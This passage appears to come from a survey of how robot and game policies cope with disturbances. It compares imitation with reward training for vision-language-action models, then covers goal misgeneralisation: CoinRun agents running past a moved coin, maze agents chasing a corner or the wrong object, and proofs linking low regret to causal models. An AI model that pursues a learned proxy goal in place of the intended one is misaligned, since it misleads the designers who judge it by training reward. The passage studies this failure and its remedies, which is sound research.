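In the last test, the simulator moved the object to a random position on the table at the fifth step. Because OpenVLA has no memory, its task after the move was much the same as in a new run that starts with the arm in an unusual pose. The timing of the move was new, but a policy that had moved the arm around a lot in training had probably been in many similar situations.

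Liu and colleagues explain the results in the same way. They plotted the arm's positions during training and found that the planner's demonstrations clustered along a few routes, while the reward-trained model's runs covered more of the workspace and more gripper angles. In the runs they examined, the reward-trained model tried again after a grasp failed or an object was moved, but the imitation model carried on without adjusting. With an unfamiliar object, the imitation model sometimes kept trying to grasp the object when it was already holding it.

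### Other explanations for the gap

The reward-trained model had also learned from demonstrations. OpenVLA's original training used a large collection of demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues added 140 for this task before starting reward training. Without those 140, the model eventually reached about the same reward but needed roughly twice as many steps. The experiment therefore compares imitation alone with imitation followed by reward training.

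A bigger problem is that the planner made no mistakes, so its demonstrations contained no examples of recovery. A person who fumbles a grasp and tries again provides one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's data may lack the variety of human demonstrations. They also had to delete about a third of the planner's actions, in which the arm barely moved, because the imitation model learned to copy these pauses and got stuck. The comparison shows that reward training beat imitation of a planner that made no mistakes. Demonstrations that included mistakes and recoveries might have narrowed the gap.

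The amount of experience probably doesn't explain the result. The 64,000 demonstrations contained about 1.26 million steps, so 16,000 demonstrations would contain about 315,000 steps. On unseen objects and tables, the reward-trained model overtook the imitation model after roughly 400,000 steps of practice, and more demonstrations didn't help the imitation model.

Another of their comparisons suggests that the model needs fresh practice as well as reward information. For *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), they used rewards to rank recorded runs, then trained the model to prefer the better ones. This did worse than PPO, which keeps collecting new runs with the current policy. They suggest that one reason is that the recorded runs differed too much from the situations the model's own actions led to. But DPO and PPO differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that fresh practice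 made the difference.

### Reward training and a real arm

These tests all took place in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on a real arm. It tested OpenVLA and π0.5, a newer VLA, on picking up and placing an object, pushing a cube, and opening and closing a drawer.

Each model first imitated 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and 1,000 simulated ones. One version stopped there. Another went on to practise for reward in simulation, with a combined training objective:

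total loss = reward-training loss + β × error in imitating the real demonstrations.

The second term keeps the model from forgetting how the real arm and camera behave while it practises in the simulator.

Reward training raised the average success rate on the real arm from 40.0% to 64.0% for OpenVLA and from 45.9% to 66.1% for π0.5. When the researchers changed the objects or the arm's starting pose in the pick-and-place task, π0.5 lost less of its success with reward training than without it. They tested one trained model per condition in two sessions, so another training run might give somewhat different figures.

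This study also tried to separate the effect of reward from the effect of better data. For the drawer-opening task, the researchers trained a model to imitate successful runs from a reward-trained policy, and report that practising directly still worked better. This evidence is useful but comes from only one task.

However, reward could not replace demonstrations. A model that had imitated only the real demonstrations was still receiving almost no reward in simulation after three million steps of practice, because it succeeded too rarely to learn. A model trained entirely in simulation succeeded in only 6.3% of pick-and-place attempts on the real arm.

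### Seventeen policies disturbed during a run

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests a much wider range of disturbances in simulation. It runs 17 policies on eight tasks and introduces 20 kinds of change while the arm is working. For example, the target object moves, an obstacle appears, the camera cuts out, or the gripper stays open on the first attempt to grasp. Average success fell by 26.5 percentage points. The drops ranged from 16.7 points for LingBot-VA to 32.5 points for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method.

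Most of the policies learned by imitation. RIPT-VLA was trained further on reward, but its success fell from 87.9% to 60.1%, a slightly larger drop than average. It kept 68% of its normal success rate, compared with 67% for OpenVLA-OFT and 79% for π0.5.

The next table compares these policies under some of the disturbances, with results averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks. Some averages differ by about a point from figures elsewhere in the benchmark.

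| Change during the run | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | π0.5 | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 87.9% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Lighting changes | 94.2% | 87.5% | 92.1% | 96.7% |
| First grasp fails | 92.9% | 81.2% | 87.9% | 78.8% |
| Target object moves | 5.4% | 5.0% | 50.4% | 52.5% |
| Carried object drops | 17.1% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 1.3% |

Liu and colleagues credit reward training with teaching a policy to retry a failed grasp, and the failed grasps in this experiment test that directly. OpenVLA-OFT, which had no reward training, recovered from nearly all of them, and RIPT-VLA did no better, so a policy can evidently learn to retry from imitation.

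The contrast with the 2025 result is even sharper when the object moves during a run. Liu and colleagues' reward-trained model succeeded in 74.5% of these runs, and RIPT-VLA in 5.0%. State coverage most likely explains the difference. Liu and colleagues placed the object at random in every training run, so their model had to find it each time. The ordinary tasks behind *LIBERO-Pro2.0* use familiar layouts, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that policies often reach for an object's usual position after it has moved. RIPT-VLA succeeded in only 31.7% of runs even when the object had moved before the run started. If it practised only in familiar layouts, it could earn reward without learning to find an object that had moved.

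Liu and colleagues moved the object near the start of the run, while *LIBERO-Pro2.0* moves it as the arm approaches to grasp it. The benchmark doesn't test RIPT-VLA from before its reward training, so we can't tell whether reward training made that policy more or less robust. The result does show that reward training doesn't guarantee recovery from a moved object.

### Demonstrations that include disturbances

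If the planner's tidy demonstrations were part of the problem in the 2025 experiment, better demonstrations should help. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests this by training π0.5 further, by imitation, on a mixture of 800 ordinary demonstrations and 800 with a changed object position, receptacle position, path, camera or robot state. The test tasks were not part of this extra training.

| Change, before or during the run | π0.5 | After extra demonstrations |
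|---|---|---|
| Object position | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Receptacle position | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Camera position | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Robot state | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

The improvement with obstacles is very large, and the extra training used no reward. These kinds of disturbance were no longer unseen, but the same is true of the failed grasps that a reward-trained model practises with. The advantage of reward training is that the policy makes its own mistakes during training, so nobody has to think of them and demonstrate how to correct them.

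### When fresh images help

The benchmark's frozen-observation score is the drop in success from freezing the images under a disturbance, minus the drop from freezing them in a normal run. OpenVLA-OFT scored −46.1 when an object was moved, mostly because it rarely succeeded then even with live images.

All five policies in this test had negative scores when averaged over all 20 disturbances, from −4.1 for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. The highest single score came from π0.5 when the object it was carrying dropped. It succeeded in 65.3% of those runs with live images and in 19.4% with frozen ones. In undisturbed runs, freezing the images at the same point lowered success only from 93.3% to 88.1%. The score is (65.3 − 19.4) − (93.3 − 88.1) = +40.7. This is strong evidence that π0.5 used new images to find the dropped object, although it had learned mainly by imitation. RIPT-VLA was not among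 the five policies, so the benchmark doesn't show whether reward training improves the use of new images.

Replaying actions from an undisturbed run lowered success on average, but it had opposite effects depending on whether the disturbance had changed the scene or only the images. The table shows this for π0.5.

| Change during the run | Live policy | Replayed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Camera moves | 16.3% | 98.8% |
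| Lighting changes | 92.1% | 98.8% |
| Receptacle moves | 76.9% | 7.5% |
| Target object moves | 50.4% | 0.0% |
| Carried object drops | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| First grasp fails | 87.6% | 1.9% |

When only the camera or lighting changed, the recorded actions still suited the scene, as they do in an undisturbed Atari game. The live policy did worse than the recording because it reacted to misleading images. A controller that ignored its camera would therefore look very robust in a test that changed only the images. When something in the scene moved, the recording almost always failed and feedback was essential.

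OpenVLA-OFT's performance in these tests calls for some caution because its replays succeeded only about half the time even when just the lighting changed, while the other four policies' replays succeeded at least 90% of the time. The benchmark includes no explanation for this difference. Whatever caused it may also have lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success with frozen images, and so affected its score of −46.1.

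Observing more often didn't reliably help either, since new observations are of little use to a policy that can't respond to them properly. These policies plan a batch of actions from each observation. Across five disturbances, average success was 21.6% when they carried out the whole batch before observing again, 24.1% when they carried out half, and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth.

### Several disturbances at once

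Policies that coped with individual disturbances often failed when two occurred together. π0.5 succeeded in 76.9% of runs with a moved receptacle, 65.3% with a dropped object, and 22.9% with both. If the two disturbances had caused failures independently, it would have succeeded in about 50% of runs with both. It succeeded in 94.2% of runs with a reworded instruction, but only 17.5% when the object was also dropped. The simulated ANYmal showed a similar weakness when an adversary combined disturbances that individually could not make it fall.

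The most dramatic results may be misleading. When the object both fit its container more tightly and had a different colour, the five policies succeeded only 9.2% to 12.9% of the time, compared with 69.6% to 99.2% with either change alone. All five low rates are suspiciously close to 12.5%, or one task in eight, and the benchmark has eight tasks. Perhaps the combined changes made all but one of the tasks nearly impossible.

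With another pair of disturbances, adding the second raised the success rate instead of lowering it. The policies succeeded in 15.3% to 21.4% of runs when something blocked the receptacle, and in 60.0% to 80.8% when the simulator also shifted the arm's joints. Shifting the arm shouldn't unblock the receptacle, so one disturbance may have changed the timing or effect of the other. The benchmark shows that success with separate disturbances is a poor predictor of success with both, but its figures don't reliably measure how much harder a combination is.

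### Rewarding different ways to succeed

Ordinary reward training gives every successful run the same reward. In *Many Ways to Succeed*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for unusual successes, hoping a policy with several ways to do a task would cope better when conditions changed. Their method, DRIVE, encourages variety within one policy, whereas the earlier experiment with simulated walkers trained several policies to differ from one another.

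As ordinary reward training progressed, a policy's runs became more alike overall, but its successful runs became more different from one another. In another test, two versions of the VLA π0, one trained by imitation and one by reward, had up to 256 attempts at each of 32 starting situations. The reward-trained version needed far fewer attempts to succeed, but the imitation-trained version narrowed the gap when it had many attempts. This suggests that the imitation-trained model could already produce many of the right movements and that reward training made them more reliable.

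DRIVE calculates its bonus as follows:

1. It collects a group of runs with the same task and starting conditions.
2. It measures how similar each pair of runs is, on a scale from 0 to 1, using the policy's internal representation of the images. The measure allows for one run being faster than another.
3. It gives each run a variety score of 1 minus its average similarity to the others.
4. It rescales the scores of the successful runs so that the most ordinary success gets 0 and the most unusual gets 1. Failed runs get 0.
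5. It multiplies the result by a constant α and adds it to the reward.

For example, suppose three runs succeed, with average similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their variety scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to 0, 0.33 and 1. If α is 0.1, the bonuses are 0, 0.033 and 0.1, slightly reduced for longer runs. Li and colleagues' formula therefore gives some successes a larger reward than others, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal.

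They tested two VLAs on three sets of simulated tasks, under the conditions used in training and under changed ones.

| Model | Training | Training conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Imitation | 36.6% | 29.2% |
| π0 | Reward | 66.6% | 48.1% |
| π0 | Reward with variety bonus | 69.3% | 53.4% |
| π0.5 | Imitation | 66.6% | 57.9% |
| π0.5 | Reward | 85.9% | 71.1% |
| π0.5 | Reward with variety bonus | 88.2% | 73.1% |

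Ordinary reward training raised success rates everywhere, but the models didn't keep a larger share of their normal success rate when conditions changed. π0 kept 80% after imitation and 72% after reward training, while π0.5 kept 87% and 83%. On the tasks modelled on those of Liu and colleagues, reward training left the share about the same for both models. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the share rose from 70% with imitation to 80% with reward, averaged over all their changed conditions. The advantage they found may therefore depend on the model or the demonstrations.

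The variety bonus helped π0 more under changed conditions than under familiar ones, as its designers hoped. With π0.5, it added 2.3 points under training conditions and 2.0 under changed ones, which looks more like a general improvement than a gain in robustness. A simpler change to PPO, which loosens a limit on how much each update can raise an action's probability, reached 72.6% under changed conditions, almost as high as the 73.1% with the bonus.

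Li and colleagues also tested ordinary reward training and DRIVE on real robot arms, which had to ring a bell or press a stapler. With distracting objects, a different tabletop background or changed lighting, DRIVE succeeded in 88 of 120 trials (73.3%) and ordinary reward training in 77 (64.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. The changes were purely visual and in place before each run, so the arms never had to recover from an object that moved while they were reaching for it.

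## Game agents that act capably towards the wrong goal

A robot arm that reaches for an object's old position after the object has moved may be controlling its movements well, even though it is going to the wrong place. A push test measures whether a policy returns to what it was doing before the push, which may not be the intended task.

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a failure in which a policy keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one the reward was meant to teach. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in small video games in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they called it "objective robustness failure".

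### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, the coin is the only source of reward and any collision with an obstacle is fatal. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

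Koch and colleagues trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. No single list of actions would work in so many levels, so the agent, unlike the Brute, had to learn to react to the screen. For the test, they moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, picking up the coin only when it was in the way. Recordings of agents trained in the same way, collected in *coinrun videos*, show the character still dodging monsters and obstacles, then receiving no reward as time runs out.

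Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and measured how often the agent collected a moved coin. It did so in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right collected the coin in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive, rather than any pursuit of the coin. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

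Most of these researchers worked outside academia or for Aligned AI, a company whose method they were promoting, so they had a reason to make the ordinary agent look bad. But the agent's behaviour matches the other groups' results. Their method raised the rate to 71.70% only after the agent had practised in levels with moved coins and a person had chosen between two candidate rewards, so a moved coin was no longer an unseen disturbance.

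### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. The rates appear only in a graph, which shows these failures falling to roughly a third when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of levels. In that training, an agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2% of the available reward, so a small penalty made a large difference.

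*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which the training coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. The resulting agent could collect coins anywhere in the level, including the 80% where it had never seen one. The training coins only had to be far enough from the end wall that running to the wall didn't always collect the coin.

But a rare exception won't always be enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this problem with a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. They measure failure by *regret*, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most any policy could earn in the same conditions.

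Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best, it may stop at this policy. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes after training, and the mouse loses more than 0.5 in each of those, its average loss is more than 0.45. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. Their theorem shows that such a policy can count as nearly optimal in training, but not that training will find it.

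The proposed remedy is an adversary that chooses the mazes where the policy has the most regret. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise the mouse's regret by moving the cheese away from the corner, so these mazes stop being rare in training. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the lowest achievable loses at most 0.02 under any mixture of the available mazes. An adversary that minimised reward could choose mazes in which no policy can do well, and the mouse would learn nothing about the cheese from them.

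The guarantee depends on a nearly perfect search, a correct reward in the unusual mazes and the ability to train in them. In experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust to this failure than ordinary domain randomisation, but did not always prevent it.

### Cheese, gems and stars

In one of Koch and colleagues' maze experiments, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The mazes differed from run to run, so the agent had to find a new route each time, and it did this well.

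In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow gem in a random position. Given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went to the star. The training reward never distinguished between colour and shape, so neither choice is a mistake by that standard, and the star is wrong only if the designer wanted gems.

A third experiment shows that a policy can also learn to pursue a means to the reward beyond the point where it is useful. The agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

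### Correcting errors on the way to the wrong place

Feedback reduces the distance to whatever the policy has learned to approach. The scalar system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) can show the difference between this and the intended task. Suppose there is now a visible target, r, and the reward depends on how close x is to it. In every training run r is zero. Two possible policies are

u = −0.7x  and  u = −0.7x + 0.5r.

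The two policies take identical actions in training, where the target is at 0, so they earn identical rewards and recover equally well from any push. If the target moves to 1, the second policy halves its distance to the new target at each step. The first still halves its distance to 0, so it settles there, one unit from the target, and quickly returns there after a push.

More training with r at zero would not help the first policy, for the same reason that training from (1, 0) never changed the gain on the second coordinate in the two-dimensional example. Random actions would have fixed the problem in that example, but here they change x and not r. Similarly, exploring a CoinRun level never moves the coin away from the wall.

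State coverage therefore has to include the position of the target, as it did for the robot arms.

### Does the agent have a goal?

Koch and colleagues say that a policy has a goal if describing it as having one helps to predict its behaviour. The network need not represent the goal anywhere, so the word "goal" may suggest more than these experiments show.

It is easy to misidentify the goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent seemed to be trying to reach the end wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall". PPO also trains a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from each screen. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no clear difference to them. The critic and the policy had therefore learned different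 things from the same reward.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin. They tested whether an agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved performance, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state requested it only after the agent had made mistakes. This evidence suggests that the agent had learned nothing about the coin that could affect its choice, rather than that it weighed the coin against the end of the level and preferred the latter.

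A more formal test in Koch and colleagues' later work compares how probable a path on a grid would be if it came from a goal-seeking agent or from a "device", a simple table of reactions. The test gave a probability of over 99.9% that the path came from an agent, whether it led to the goal's old position or its new one. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. But the researchers constructed these paths by hand, and the device's reactions depended only on the kind of square in front of it. A table that also used the device's position could have produced the path to the goal's old position without representing a goal.

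Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide better evidence that goals can predict behaviour. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then offered each agent a choice between two objects in 276 new combinations. They gave every object a score for each agent, using some of the choices, and predicted the rest from

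probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, whereas the agent in the earlier maze had followed colour, so the preference evidently depends on details of the set-up. It also depends on the order of training. Most of the agents had trained on one object and then on another, and features of the first object still attracted them after the second stage. An agent's latest reward may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do in a new maze.

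Failures of goal and failures of skill may not be separate. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that judging a target requires skill, since an agent has to know whether it can reach the target and how. An agent that heads for an impossible target may have misjudged its own abilities. This objection applies mainly to agents that choose among explicit targets, and is weaker for CoinRun, where the agent could reach the coin but ran past it.

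### What low regret implies about knowledge

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment, including changes to the target, must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A *causal model* describes which things affect which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effects of an intervention.

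The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must decide whether to bring an umbrella without seeing the weather, and earns a point for being right. The chance of rain is 20%. We tell the agent that someone will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The total chance of rain is then q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches 50% when q is 0.375. An ideal agent starts bringing the umbrella at that point, so someone who knows only its decision for each q can calculate the original 20% chance of rain.

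We can then repeat the test while also forcing something else to change.

| Other change | Chance of rain if nobody forces it | Agent switches at q = |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.375 |
| Force clouds to appear | 40% | 0.167 |
| Force a barometer to read "rain" | 20% | 0.375 |

The switching point depends on clouds but not on the barometer, although both normally go with rain, so we can tell from the agent's decisions which of them is a cause of rain. Richens and Everitt show how to reconstruct the whole model in this way, including variables that the agent can't observe.

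If the agent has some regret, the reconstruction is less exact. An agent that may lose up to 0.1 points on average could switch anywhere between about 0.31 and 0.44, which would put the estimated chance of rain between 11% and 27%. Weak causal links may disappear from the model.

"Learned a causal model" here means that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct one, not that the network has a separate part that simulates the world. The theorem also rests on several assumptions:

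- The agent has low regret under every mixture of *local interventions*, which change one or more variables without reference to the others, for example by fixing a value or shifting it by a constant. These must cover all the relevant variables in the environment.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. If bringing an umbrella were always best, the agent's decisions would reveal nothing about rain.
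- The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the reward. Bringing an umbrella doesn't change the weather.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions in which a variable matters but never affects the best decision.

The agent is also told which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the result applies equally to an agent that performs just as well without being told.

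### Why surviving pushes is not enough

A walking robot that recovers from a few kinds of push is far from meeting these conditions. A push changes only the robot's position and speed. The theorem requires low regret when friction, loads, motor strength and all other relevant factors change too, separately and in combination.

A controller can also recover from a disturbance and still have high regret. The real robot that stopped partway across an incline didn't fall, but it earned much less reward than a robot that kept walking. And the theorem excludes tasks in which actions change the state that determines the reward, such as walking, grasping and most games. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend it to these tasks, since excluding them mainly simplifies the proof.

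A controller can recover from a disturbance with little information about the system. The scalar law u = −0.7x has a policy of just one number, yet it brings the state back to zero after a push of any size. It stabilises any system with a growth factor between −0.3 and 1.7, so its success doesn't show which of these systems it is controlling. The controller that estimated its motor's strength needed more information because it had to handle a change in the system itself.

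The CoinRun agent fails the theorem's condition in a different way. It copes with thousands of new levels but has high regret under a simple intervention, moving the coin. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think the agent learned that the coin causes the reward.

The theorem improves on the good regulator theorem of 1970. Richens and Everitt note that the older theorem proves only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. People often summarise it as the stronger claim that "every good controller must contain a model of the system it controls".

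*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the argument to control tasks in which actions do change the state, provided that the agent can observe the state fully. It proves that an agent with low enough regret on a sufficiently varied set of goals, such as steering the environment into different states, must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions. A walker trained only to move forward doesn't meet this condition, because it has only one goal no matter how many ways people push it.
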